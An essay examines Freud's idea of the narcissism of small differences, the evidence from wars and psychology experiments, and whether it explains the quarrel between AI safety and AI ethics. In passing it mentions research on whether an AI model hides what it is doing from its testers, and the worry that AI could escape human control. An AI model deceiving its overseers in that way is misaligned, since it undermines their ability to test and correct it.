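# The narcissism of small differences in effective altruism and AI safety

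## Freud's claim, 1917 to 1930, and the groups it is now applied to

The narcissism of small differences ("minor differences" in some translations) is Sigmund Freud's name for hostility between closely related groups over minor distinctions. Freud, the Viennese founder of psychoanalysis, noticed that neighbouring peoples with much in common often feud with and ridicule one another. His examples included the Spaniards and the Portuguese, and the English and the Scots. He used "narcissism" to mean self-love. The idea is roughly that people who are attached to their own ways take a neighbour's slightly different ways as an affront.

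Pål Kolstø's review article *The "narcissism of minor differences"-theory* (2007) traces later uses of the phrase, from a professor's rows with his colleagues to the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Alain de Mijolla writes in the dictionary entry *Narcissism of Minor Differences* that psychoanalysts have applied it to their own disagreements. More recently, people have used it to explain why those who worry about artificial intelligence criticize each other so harshly.

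Freud never built a theory out of it. He gave the idea a few sentences in each of three works, and those who cite him tend to run together three claims that need quite different evidence:

- Similar groups often feud. A handful of good examples is enough to show this.
- Similar groups feud more than dissimilar groups do. Call this the comparative claim. Examples cannot settle it, because it depends on the base rate: how often conflict occurs among all the pairs of groups that could have fought, including those that did not.
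- The small difference causes the hostility, and does not merely justify it afterwards. Call this the causal claim. Two towns that compete for the same trade may come to mock each other's accents, but in that case the accents explain the jokes and not the quarrel.

### What Freud wrote

The phrase first appears in *The Taboo of Virginity*, an essay about customs that keep a bridegroom from taking his bride's virginity. Freud wrote it in 1917 and published it in 1918, later grouping it with two older papers as *Contributions to the Psychology of Love*. He read such taboos as evidence of a force that opposes love by rejecting women as strange and hostile. For support he cited the British anthropologist Ernest Crawley. By Freud's account, Crawley held that a "taboo of personal isolation" separates each individual from the rest, and that where people are much the same, it is their "minor differences"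 that make them feel like strangers and enemies. Freud found it tempting to derive from this the hostility that, in every human relationship, overcomes fellow feeling and the commandment to love one another.

Freud went no further than calling the idea "tempting", but this passage is the closest he came to the causal claim, because in it he makes the small difference the basis of the hostility. However, he was writing about individuals. The passage doesn't mention groups or make any comparison with people who differ a lot, and Crawley is the only authority it cites.

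Crawley's *The Mystic Rose* (1902) is weak support for Freud's claim. The book is a study of marriage customs among peoples whom Crawley, like most anthropologists of his day, called primitive. Crawley wrote, in the phrase Freud borrowed, that a taboo of personal isolation surrounds every individual, so that in theory any two people need a go-between. His example was a man in the New Hebrides so holy that a white man's gifts had to pass through a third person's hands.

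However, the reason Crawley gave was that people believed touch, food or mere nearness could pass on another person's weakness, sickness or ill will. He thought that a man hides his bodily functions from strangers, who may be enemies, and is also more careful with the people he lives with than with his friends, but this closeness comes from sharing a house, not from being alike. Freud himself added the emphasis on small differences. Alvin Burstein, whose 1999 paper on ethnic violence Kolstø cites, wrote that Freud misquoted Crawley, who had said that all differences between people cause trouble, not only the minor ones.

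Four years after the essay, Freud moved from individuals to nations. In *Group Psychology and the Analysis of the Ego* (1921), he argued that a group is held together by love in a very wide sense, meaning the emotional ties that bind members to a leader and to one another. To make the case, he first described how people get on without such ties, starting with Schopenhauer's fable of porcupines that huddle together for warmth on a cold day, prick one another, draw apart, and move back and forth until they find a bearable distance.

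Freud went on to say that almost every lasting intimate relation, including marriage, friendship and the relation between parents and children, contains some aversion hidden by repression. Business partners, he said, show it more openly. He wrote that when a marriage connects two families, each thinks itself the better born, and that neighbouring towns are jealous rivals. He also wrote that the South German cannot endure the North German, the Englishman runs down the Scot, and the Spaniard despises the Portuguese.

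Freud's familiar examples support the claim that similar groups often feud, as far as a list of examples can. But the passage counts against the claim that similar groups feud more than dissimilar ones. Freud wrote next that, after all this, nobody should be astonished that greater differences lead to "an almost insuperable repugnance", and he named the French and the Germans, "the Aryan" and "the Semite", and white people and people of colour. In 1921, then, he thought hostility grew with difference, and he used the squabbling neighbours to show how little it takes to start a dislike. Anton Blok, a Dutch anthropologist who later tried to turn the idea into a full theory of conflict, thought Freud came close to undermining his own discovery with the remark about greater differences.

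Freud offered his only mechanism in the same pages. Self-love, he wrote, works to preserve the individual, and it treats any divergence from a person's own line of development as a criticism of it and a demand to change it. On this account, an Englishman resents a Scot's way of doing things because it shows him that the English way is not the only one. The mechanism is somewhat plausible, but it covers any divergence, large or small, and Freud admitted that he did not know why people should be so sensitive to just these details.

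Freud also mentioned a rival explanation, that people in close relations have many occasions for conflicts of interest. He called it "probably far too rational" and moved on without arguing the point. But it is a good explanation, because neighbours have borders, markets and inheritances to quarrel over, and distant strangers mostly do not. If it is correct, similar groups will feud often, but not because of their small differences.

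Later retellings of the 1921 argument tend to leave out Freud's view that when people form a group, the intolerance between them disappears for as long as the group lasts. Members put up with each other's peculiarities and behave as though they were all the same. He thought common interest alone could not sustain this, because the tolerance would end when the advantage did, although he granted that people who work together usually grow attached beyond what is profitable. If he was right, a habit that irritates people in a rival group should stop irritating them once both groups become one, so the size of a difference matters less than where people draw the boundary between groups.

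The third and most famous passage is in *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930). Freud started from an inborn inclination to aggression, which civilised life forces people to hold back and which they do not like giving up. A small community has the advantage that its members can direct this aggression at outsiders. It is always possible to bind a large number of people together in love, he wrote, "so long as there are other people left over" to take the aggression. His examples of feuding communities were the Spaniards and Portuguese, the North and South Germans, and the English and Scots. He said he had called this the narcissism of small differences, a name "which does not do much to explain it". He now explained the feuding as "a convenient and relatively harmless satisfaction of the inclination to aggression" that makes it easier for the members of each community to hold together.

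This is the most useful thing Freud said on the subject, but it fits badly with the claim that small differences cause hostility. Here people are already aggressive and looking for a target, and the small difference gives them an occasion. Earlier in the same chapter, he remarked that opposition need not be enmity, and that people merely misuse it as an occasion for enmity.

The explanation does not need a similar target either. Freud's next examples were the Jews in Christian Europe, everyone outside the early Church, and the bourgeoisie in Soviet Russia. Any outgroup (a group that people define themselves against) will serve, and neighbours happen to be within reach. The sentence in which Freud wrote "relatively harmless" goes on to mention the medieval massacres of the Jews, and Kolstø observes that he wrote the book only three years before Hitler came to power.

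Freud's plainest statement of the comparative claim is in *Moses and Monotheism* (1939), outside these three passages, which Kolstø treats as everything Freud wrote on the matter. Freud said there that the Jews differ from the peoples they live among, though not fundamentally and often in ways that are hard to define. He added that racial intolerance is, "strange to say", stronger over small differences than over fundamental ones.

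Freud offered no evidence for this and did not mention that he had suggested the opposite in 1921. The claim comes in the middle of a long list of reasons for antisemitism. He argued that a majority needs a minority to dislike if its solidarity is to be complete, and that the Jews' small numbers invite suppression. He gave more weight to their having survived every persecution than to the small differences. He also thought there were deeper motives behind all this, among them jealousy of a people who claimed to be God's favourite.

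Readers still disagree about whether Freud thought that small differences cause hostility. The psychiatrist David Werman, reviewing the idea in 1988, took him to mean that people use them to rationalise hostility they already feel. Kolstø objects that Freud wrote of greater differences *leading to* repugnance, which is causal language. The 1917 essay supports the causal reading because it treats difference as the basis of hostility, while the 1930 book supports Werman's because it comes close to treating difference as a pretext.

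Later psychoanalysts did little to settle this. De Mijolla singles out one exception, a 1993 paper by Glen Gabbard on hatred in love relationships. Gabbard stressed that people want a loved person to be like them and are hurt and disappointed to find that he or she is not. Freud's own account had no mechanism that closeness would strengthen. Disappointment is such a mechanism, since few people feel it when a stranger disagrees with them.

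### The groups in the AI quarrels

Freud extended the point beyond nations. Shortly before the porcupine passage in *Group Psychology*, he wrote that if differences of scientific opinion ever came to matter to groups as religion once had, the intolerance of the Wars of Religion would return. That remark fits the people who argue about AI better than the one about the Portuguese does, because they differ mostly in their opinions about what the technology will do, how soon, and whose job it is to stop it. Four overlapping groups come up repeatedly.

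Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then to do it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, on its page *What is effective altruism?*, describes this as using evidence and reason to benefit others as much as possible, and the community as people who make helping others a significant part of their lives. According to Giving What We Can's page of the same title, members of its team and of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, coined the term in 2012 when they founded the Centre.

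The definition does not specify a cause. Some effective altruists give to malaria prevention, some work to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and some have concluded that keeping humanity from destroying itself matters most. Concern about AI entered the movement mainly through this last group.

The rationalist community centres on LessWrong, an internet forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. To think more accurately, its members study how human judgement goes wrong, try to attach probabilities to their beliefs, and make a point of changing their minds in public. Yudkowsky had been writing for years about the danger of machines smarter than people, so the forum was discussing AI risk well before most computer scientists took it up. Many people are both rationalists and effective altruists. The two groups have different aims, and an insider can usually tell a member of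 one from a member of the other within a few minutes, but an outsider would have trouble doing so.

AI safety is a field of work, not a community in the sense that effective altruism is. It addresses severe risks from highly capable AI, above all the loss of human control. Much of the work is on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Others in the field test models for dangerous abilities or work on laws and treaties.

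Many of AI safety's early researchers were effective altruists or rationalists, and much of its early money came from donors close to EA. The largest was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which drew mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI companies, universities and governments now employ safety researchers, and many of them have no tie to EA or don't want one.

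AI ethics is work on the harms and injustices of AI in use, such as bias, surveillance and decisions nobody is accountable for. An AI ethics researcher might ask whether a hiring program rejects women more often than equally qualified men, while an AI safety researcher might ask whether a model hides what it is doing from the people testing it. People in AI ethics want the companies and agencies that use such systems to be accountable for the results, and in some cases they want the systems withdrawn.

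The field grew out of computer science, law, the social sciences and civil rights campaigning, with little influence from LessWrong or money from EA. It overlaps with AI safety more in subject than in people. Researchers in both fields examine the same models, criticise the same companies and often ask for similar remedies, such as outside testing and disclosure requirements, but they came to the work by different routes and mostly have different funders.

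## Testing the idea on wars and in the laboratory, from the 1990s on

Until about 1990, psychoanalysts did most of the writing on the narcissism of small differences. Then Yugoslavia broke up, and political scientists, anthropologists and journalists took over the idea. The Serbs, Croats and Bosnians who fought each other in the 1990s spoke the same language, dressed alike and watched the same films. They belonged to three religions, but after decades of communism, belonging to one often meant only that a person's grandparents had practised it.

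In 1993 the American political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted a "clash of civilizations", in which the worst conflicts would be between peoples with very different cultures. As Kolstø points out, the genocide in Rwanda came just a year later. The Hutu and the Tutsi shared a language, a religion and a political culture, and had often intermarried. Some commentators concluded that the worst conflicts were instead between similar peoples. Kolstø describes one version of this argument, in which people who are hard to tell apart use violence to create the boundary they lack.

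### The strong version and its critics

In 1998 the anthropologist Anton Blok argued that small cultural differences matter more than large ones in producing violence, and that hierarchy and large differences make for relative stability and peace. Besides Yugoslavia and Rwanda, he cited the Russian and American civil wars, since people usually describe civil wars as more merciless than other wars.

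However, some of Blok's own examples have a simpler explanation. The Burakumin of Japan look and speak like other Japanese, but for centuries they had to live apart and do despised work such as butchery. After their official emancipation in 1871, local farmers persecuted them, and Blok wrote that the farmers feared being reduced to the same status. He said much the same of poor whites in the American South after the abolition of slavery. Kolstø objects that status anxiety and economic competition, not cultural closeness, explain the violence in both cases. In fairness to Blok, people in both cases did turn violent when a large difference in legal rank shrank, but they were afraid of losing the rank itself.

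By the end of his article, Blok had softened his claim. He granted that small differences do not automatically lead to violence, and that every case where a loss of differences ended in extreme violence also involved an unstable state. That leaves open how much of the violence an unstable state explains by itself.

Michael Ignatieff, a Canadian journalist, did the most to popularize the phrase. In 1993, in a Serbian command post in eastern Slavonia, he asked a reservist what distinguished a Serb from a Croat. The man first said that they smoked different cigarettes. Then he said that the Croats thought they were better than the Serbs, "fancy Europeans and everything", when both were just "Balkan rubbish".

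Ignatieff published two versions of his interpretation of this. In the shorter one, he argues that modern life makes people more alike, that they react by insisting on their remaining differences, and that the smaller a difference really is, the larger they imagine it to be. The reservist's second answer doesn't fit this very well, because it is a complaint about who looks down on whom.

In the longer version Ignatieff gave most of this up. He wrote that a difference that looks minor from outside may feel major from inside, and that "no human difference matters much until it becomes a privilege." He kept only the claim that the hostility between two groups is unrelated to the size of their differences as a detached observer would measure them. Kolstø thinks this may well be true, but it isn't what most people mean by the phrase. It is also much weaker than the comparative claim, because if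 there is no relation, you can't use the similarity of two groups to predict how badly they will get on.

Kolstø also objects that people often seize on differences after a conflict has begun. The Turkish political scientist Türkkaya Ataöv attributed conflicts in Central Asia to minor differences, but added that groups magnify such differences once they disagree, and tend to create them if there are none. If so, the groups could have used a large difference just as well.

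Another difficulty is that whether a difference is "minor" depends on the observer. Werman, for example, diagnosed the narcissism of small differences in a humanities professor who described a heated argument with a colleague and, in Werman's view, had no idea how trivial it was. Kolstø partly sympathizes with the professor, since most researchers have met outsiders who cannot see why their subject matters. This is a serious problem for applying the idea to specialists, because the people who call a difference small are usually those who understand it least.

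Kolstø also lists genocides in which the killers and victims differed greatly, such as those of the Australian Aborigines and the Native Americans. He compares the strong version of the idea to homeopathy: if smaller differences always produced more hostility, the worst conflicts would be over differences too small to detect. This refutes the strong version, but not the more careful claim that hostility peaks when differences are small but still visible.

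He proposes looking at whether people describe a difference as threatening. People who see another group as a limb of their own body experience separation as an amputation, while those who see it as a sibling find separation painful but bearable. This seems sensible, but it mostly shifts the question to why some differences come to look threatening.

### Counting the pairs that did not fight

All of these arguments rest on lists of conflicts. In *Identity and Conflict*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2006) used a simple count to show how misleading such lists can be. They sorted pairs of states in each year after the Second World War by whether both belonged to the same one of Huntington's civilizations, then counted the militarized disputes, which range from armed quarrels over fishing to full-scale war.

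| | Pairs of states, counted once per year | Disputes | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different civilizations | 430,613 | 1,708 | 0.40% |
| Same civilization | 81,170 | 982 | 1.21% |

The yearly rate of disputes was three times as high within a civilization as across civilizations, which does not support Huntington. Although 63.49% of the disputes crossed civilizations, so did 84.14% of all the pairs. If civilization made no difference, about 2,260 of the 2,690 disputes would have crossed civilizations, but only 1,708 did.

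People who cite Yugoslavia and Rwanda on Freud's behalf need the same kind of base rate.

The threefold gap doesn't show that Freud was right either, because states of the same civilization tend to be near each other. Neighbours can reach each other more easily, and they have more to quarrel about, which is the explanation Freud dismissed as too rational. Gartzke and Gleditsch compare this to families, whose members quarrel often because they see so much of one another.

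To separate the effect of cultural similarity from that of geographic proximity, they estimated the odds of a new dispute while controlling for distance, shared borders, trade, wealth, democracy, alliances and relative power. They also classified states by main language, religion and ethnic group instead of using Huntington's categories, some of which seemed to be based on where wars had recently broken out.

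Some of the effect remained. A shared language raised the odds of a dispute by about half and a shared ethnic group by more than a third, while a shared religion lowered them by about a third. Gartzke and Gleditsch estimated that two states with all three in common had about 1.5 times the odds of two states with none. Similarity therefore seems to matter, but much less than a shared border, which multiplied the odds by more than seven.

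The surviving effect also probably has little to do with small differences. Among the most dangerous pairs were those in which the largest group in one state was the second-largest in the other. After 1992, a typical pair of neighbouring states with different religions had an estimated 1.5% chance of starting a dispute in a given year, or 5.6% if they shared such a group. A government that sees its own people mistreated next door has a concrete grievance. Gartzke and Gleditsch also suggest that very similar states compete for the same legitimacy, as Beijing and Taipei have by each claiming to be the true China.

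Agreement about policy had the opposite effect from shared language or ethnicity. States that voted alike in the United Nations General Assembly had fewer disputes, and once Gartzke and Gleditsch took voting into account, pairs of Christian states no longer appeared especially peaceful. Two groups with similar backgrounds can still want different things, and that difference may matter more than the similarity.

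These figures cover only disputes between states, so they exclude the killing within Rwanda. Researchers disagree about whether ethnic diversity makes civil war more likely.

### Two people and two sandwiches

In *War and Relatedness* (2013), Spolaore and Wacziarg measured the closeness of populations by genetic distance, using genes that natural selection does not act on. These genes change at a fairly steady rate, so the differences between two populations indicate how long ago they had common ancestors. They treated genetic distance as a summary of everything that parents pass on to children, including habits and tastes, and did not claim that genes cause wars.

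They examined 13,175 pairs of countries between 1816 and 2001, of which 5.65% were ever in a militarized conflict. Of the 275 pairs that fought a full-scale war, almost 54% were in the most closely related quarter of all pairs. Only 10 were in the most distant quarter, and 7 of those involved South Africa, which was run by a white elite but counts as distant from Europe because most of its population is African.

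Geography accounts for much of this, as it did in Gartzke and Gleditsch's work. Without controls, an increase of one standard deviation in genetic distance was associated with a 69% lower chance of ever being in conflict. With geography and colonial history held constant, the figure fell to 24%. It rose to 37% when Spolaore and Wacziarg used the populations of 1500 to correct for errors in the data and for later migration and conquest. Even the 24% figure is evidence for the comparative claim, at least among states.

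To explain the result, they imagine two people in a room with a chicken sandwich and a ham sandwich. If their tastes are alike, they will want the same sandwich and may fight over it. If they also have to share a television, similar tastes help, because they will agree on what to watch. So similarity makes conflict more likely over rival goods, which one side can have only if the other goes without, and less likely over public goods, which both sides enjoy or suffer together. States have mostly fought over territory and resources, so related peoples fight more. Inside a country, where groups also argue over shared laws and policies, Spolaore and Wacziarg expect that similarity could make conflict either more or less likely.

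In an earlier version of the paper, Spolaore and Wacziarg instead explained the finding by saying that related populations interact more and so have more issues to dispute. Both explanations are plausible, and neither involves narcissism. In the sandwich example, the two people fight because of what they have in common, not because of any small differences between them.

Relatedness had no measurable effect on how severe a conflict became once it had started, which counts against the idea that wars between kin are especially merciless. The effect seemed to reverse for countries with a common border, though Spolaore and Wacziarg warn against making much of so few cases. Even a tentative reversal is awkward for Freud, since most of his examples were neighbours. Spolaore and Wacziarg also found that religious similarity made conflict more likely, where Gartzke and Gleditsch had found the opposite.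 The two teams measured religion differently, but the disagreement suggests that nobody should rely heavily on any one kind of similarity.

### Similar groups in the laboratory

Wars are a crude test of a claim about feelings, and researchers cannot make two countries more alike. In the laboratory, psychologists can instead tell members of a group that another group is very similar to theirs, or quite different, and measure how strongly those members then favour their own group.

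The proposed mechanism is distinctiveness threat, the discomfort of belonging to a group that seems too similar to another. It comes from the social identity theory of Henri Tajfel and John Turner, who argued that people want their groups to stand out favourably from others. The theory predicts that when another group is nearly the same, members will favour their own to restore the difference. A rival theory predicts that people favour their own group more when the other is clearly different.

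Jetten, Spears and Postmes (2004), in *Intergroup Distinctiveness and Differentiation*, pooled 60 tests and could not distinguish the overall effect of similarity on bias from zero. START (2012), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, gives the average correlation as 0.046, which accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in bias.

However, the average combines two opposite patterns. Similarity increased bias on measures of behaviour, such as how people divide resources, as social identity theory predicts. Difference increased bias on measures of judgment, such as how people rate the other group. The neighbours Freud described ridiculed and despised one another, and contempt seems closer to a judgment than to a division of resources. If so, the laboratory results count against his claim about contempt between similar groups.

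People who identified strongly with their group showed more bias against a similar group, while those who identified weakly showed more against a different one. Jetten, Spears and Postmes also tested three other factors that Tajfel and Turner had thought important, including how relevant the other group was, and none made a reliable difference. *Similarity as a Source of Differentiation* (Jetten, Spears and Manstead, 2001) had already reported the pattern among strong identifiers in two studies, one that measured how attached people were to their group and one that manipulated it. The manipulation makes it less likely that some other trait of committed members explains the result.

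The 2017 paper *The Side Effect of Egalitarian Norms* describes a similar reaction outside the usual student rivalries. Participants read about biological similarities or differences between gay and heterosexual people. Under egalitarian norms, reading about similarities increased prejudice, but only among men whose self-esteem was closely tied to being men.

Kolstø's point about homeopathy has a partial answer in *Defining Dimensions of Distinctiveness* (Jetten, Spears and Manstead, 1998), which argued that bias should be greatest at moderate distinctiveness, where two groups are different enough for people to tell them apart but similar enough for the resemblance to bother them. This is more reasonable than the claim that the smallest differences are the worst, but it is harder to test on real disputes, because almost any quarrel can be described as one over a moderate difference once it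 has started.

The experiments give the causal claim some support, mainly for committed members and for what people do rather than what they think. START was highly confident that the findings would apply to violent extremists. That seems overconfident, because most of the supporting studies used students and fairly mild measures.

### The more mainstream neighbour

Judith White and Ellen Langer proposed in 1999 that the direction of the difference matters as well as its size. They argued that members of a minority tend to dislike a similar group that is closer to the mainstream, because outsiders may treat the two as the same and the minority will lose what sets it apart. A similar group further from the mainstream poses no such threat. They called this pattern horizontal hostility.

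In *Horizontal Hostility* (2006), White, Schmitt and Langer found the same pattern among members of small political parties in Greece. They then asked 76 vegetarians and 37 vegans to rate each other, after reminding some of them of meat eaters. The reminder led vegans to rate vegetarians lower and vegetarians to rate vegans higher. In a third study, students at Dartmouth College became cooler towards a similar but more mainstream college when they were thinking about the mainstream, and warmer when they were reminded of a minority identity that the two colleges shared, much as Freud had said that intolerance fades when people form one group.

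A larger study only partly confirmed this. Rothgerber (2014), in *Horizontal Hostility among Non-Meat Eaters*, surveyed 431 people and grouped them by distance from the mainstream, starting with the closest: vegetarians for health reasons, vegetarians for ethical reasons, and vegans. Everyone rated the three groups on a scale from 1 to 7, and some rated meat eaters first.

The ethical vegetarians behaved as predicted. After rating meat eaters, they gave health vegetarians an average of 4.38 and vegans 5.37, but without that reminder the two scores were about the same. Vegans should have been hardest on the ethical vegetarians, the group most like them. Instead, vegans with ethical motives preferred ethical vegetarians to health vegetarians, by 5.63 to 4.89 when they had not been reminded of meat eaters. Sharing a reason for the diet apparently mattered more to them than any threat from being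 similar.

"Hostility" is also a strong word for these results, since the lowest average rating any group gave another was 4.38, above the midpoint of the scale.

White and her colleagues had also predicted that people would think worse of a similar, more mainstream group than of the mainstream itself. Other research on vegetarians suggests otherwise. *Underlying Differences Between Chinese Omnivores and Vegetarians* (2019) reports that Chinese vegetarians felt most negative about meat eaters (4.36), followed by people who choose their meat conscientiously (3.72), semi-vegetarians (3.20), other vegetarians (2.68) and vegans (2.52). *Spontaneous Verbal Descriptions of Vegans, Non-Vegan Vegetarians, and Omnivores* (2023) likewise concludes that vegetarians and vegans think worse of meat eaters than of each other, and adds that many studies don't measure attitudes towards meat eaters. Without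 that comparison, a researcher can easily mistake mild irritation between similar groups for an unusually strong hostility.

### Four checks for any dispute

The count that Gartzke and Gleditsch made for states isn't possible for most disputes, because nobody has a list of every pair of movements that could have quarrelled. Four questions can partly substitute for such a count.

1. Would settling the dispute change what either side does? This is a way to judge whether a difference is small without relying on an outsider's impression. If vegans persuaded vegetarians that eating eggs is wrong, the vegetarians would have to stop eating them, so that difference isn't trivial, however similar the two groups look to a butcher. If both sides would carry on exactly as before, the difference probably is small.

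2. Is the hostility high relative to the amount of contact? People who share employers, meetings and friends will have more rows than people who never meet. The comparison has to include the times they cooperated or simply left each other alone, which are much less memorable.

3. Is it higher than the hostility towards more distant opponents? The best evidence comes from the same people judging both groups on the same measure. The amount of criticism is a poor substitute, since people may argue more with those they have some hope of persuading, and ignore opponents they detest.

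4. Does competition for money, status or power explain the dispute equally well? Similar groups often want the same things, so this is the hardest of the four to answer. It helps to find similar groups that don't compete, or dissimilar ones that do. Rothgerber thought that vegetarians and vegans were a case of the first kind, because they do not seem to be fighting over scarce material resources, and the dislike he found among them was mild.

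## AI safety against AI ethics, 2014 to 2026

Many rationalists and effective altruists encountered Freud's phrase through the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog post *I Can Tolerate Anything Except The Outgroup* (2014), which quoted Freud on neighbouring communities and argued that the people we hate most are seldom the ones most unlike us. Alexander defined such an outgroup as "proximity plus small differences". The Nazis got on fairly well with the Japanese, who were foreign to them in almost every way, but murdered German Jews, some of whom had thought of themselves simply as German. He advised anyone trying to work out whom a person in the former Yugoslavia hates to look for the most similar group living nearby.

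Alexander's evidence was another list of conflicts, with no count of the similar neighbours who live in peace. The list also includes black and white South Africans, whom apartheid had made extremely unequal. His main example fits the definition even less well. He noticed that liberal friends who disapproved of rejoicing at Osama bin Laden's death had celebrated Margaret Thatcher's, and he concluded that the outgroup of American liberals is American conservatives. But by his own account the two groups differ in religion, food, sport and much else, and he hardly knew any conservatives even though he lived among them. The two groups also compete for control of the government, which would explain much of their hatred without Freud's theory.

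Alexander allowed one exception, the strategic alliance, which can turn even despised strangers into friends while they are useful. On that view, AI safety and AI ethics should have made peace once they faced the same companies. He called for this in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. He wrote that the leading companies did not know how to control their AIs, so people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared "murderbots" needed to get on the same side. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes this appeal and agrees with it, but reports that the two sides were still quarrelling.

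### The quarrel in public, 2022 and 2023

The best-known comparison comes from Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher then on leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on safety at OpenAI. In November 2022 he gave a talk to the university's effective altruism club, titled *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He called the timing weird because the movement had just suffered the worst disaster in its history, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange run by its donor Sam Bankman-Fried.

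Aaronson told the club that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant much the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", like the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. In the film, members of one tiny front say they hate the other more than they hate the Romans. The joke illustrates Freud's claim that people hate a near twin more than a real enemy.

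Aaronson also described a substantial political difference between the two groups. In the Physics Forums thread *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, Jarvis323 quotes him as writing that AI ethics people are almost all on the political left, while alignment people are often centrists or libertarians, and that each group may feel the other is missing the point.

A few weeks after the lecture, Timnit Gebru attacked effective altruism in *Wired*. Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on racial and gender bias in face recognition, had left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) described the movement as overwhelmingly white and male, and wrote that it was driving AI's research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems. This accusation is about money and influence,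 and has little to do with small differences between similar groups.

Two open letters brought the quarrel to a wider public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. In May the heads of the leading labs and many scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

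Several AI ethics researchers objected to the first letter almost immediately. They argued that it gave too much attention to speculative risks and too little to harms the industry was already causing. After the second letter, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, dismissed extinction risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The editors of *Nature* wrote in June that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public risk assessment, quotes that line to dispute it.

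These critics all complain that talk of extinction is a distraction that takes attention, money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now. Some have gone further and accused the companies of raising the alarm to keep regulators busy with the future.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, found that calls for the other side to keep quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected them from both camps. The safety researchers he spoke to almost never objected to ethics research, only to being told that their own work was pernicious. He says he mostly sympathises with the safety side, and he was summarising his reading and conversations, not a count. He does give examples, and he found few in the other direction beyond the occasional snide remark from Eliezer Yudkowsky.

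Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, collected grievances from both camps. People on the ethics side had heard their concerns dismissed as "pet issues" or as a fight over status. Some had lost their careers for raising those concerns, often at companies that now invest heavily in safety. Safety people complained that critics called them a cult or a fetish instead of answering their arguments. The subject was touchy enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals and did not name anyone who had commented on the draft.

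### Whether the difference is small

Häggström calls the difference between the fields "mostly one of emphasis", since both want AI to benefit society but worry about different ways it might not. But he adds that a core issue is whether AI could really destroy humanity. Disagreement about that is more than a difference of emphasis. Whittaker would like to see less AI safety work, much of which is a waste of talented people if she is right about the ghost story, but may be among the most important work in the world if she is wrong.

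Bristow and colleagues also trace the quarrel partly to disagreement about how likely AI is to become uncontrollable. People in AI safety generally think that continued progress will eventually produce systems nobody can control, while people in AI ethics think the chance of this is negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. This disagreement leads to disputes about urgency, funding and regulation, and to the suspicion that the other side cannot be sincere. The camps also differ in values. Safety research mostly reflects a utilitarian concern for the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics research mostly reflects a concern for those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

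Vegetarians and vegans, by comparison, can at least agree on what an egg is.

Emily Bender, a linguist who wrote the paper on language models with Gebru and others, rejected the idea that the dispute was a family quarrel. In a July 2023 essay, *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, she objected that a schism is a split in something that was once whole, and that AI safety and AI ethics never were. The histories of the two fields support her. Her objection doesn't refute Freud, because his remark about Spain and Portugal doesn't require them to have been one country. It counts more heavily against Gabbard's version, in which people are hurt to find that someone they love is unlike them. Bender had no hope of finding AI safety to be like her own field, and according to Bristow and colleagues, she thought it contained nothing of value.

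Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the fullest case for a deep difference in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority, and most of the others are movements whose members hope technology will transform humanity. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap, inspired the race to build machines with general intelligence, and inherited ideas from eugenics.

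Torres concludes that even safety advocates who want a slowdown cannot be trusted, because they will join the race as soon as they think alignment is solved. If Torres is right, the difference between the two sides is large, because safety advocates want superintelligence built safely, while Torres regards the project as Western and colonial.

Häggström grants part of this. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement and kept racing, and for years safety researchers treated talk of slowing down as nearly taboo. But he accuses Gebru and Torres of unfairly quoting Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They quoted his remark that machines replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias, but cut his addition that bias needed urgent attention too.

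A simpler objection is that the origin of an idea does not show whether it is true. A forecast that AI will escape human control could be right even if everyone who first made it had objectionable views on other subjects. Bristow and colleagues make a similar point when they separate the general concept of AI safety from the particular conception that Gebru and Torres attack.

They also think "two camps" is a poor description. People disagree about open-source models, the power of large companies, how fast AI is advancing, and whether anyone can steer it, and their views on one question only loosely predict their views on the others. Security specialists, regulators and people outside rich countries often fit neither stereotype. This seems right about the many people who work on AI, but the few who write the essays and sign the letters divide more neatly into two camps.

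### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart the two fields are. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified an author as pure safety if the author's papers matched only safety terms, pure ethics if they matched only ethics terms, and mixed otherwise.

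Their main finding is that in 83.1% of co-author pairs, both people belonged to the same group. This share is called homophily, and it was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors.

These three percentages are exactly consistent if the count excludes every link to a mixed author. In that case, there are about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each link between a safety author and an ethics author, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links stay inside a field. Only about half would if the same authors had chosen partners at random. Specialists therefore tend to work within their own field, but 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were mixed, and the headline figure seems to exclude them.

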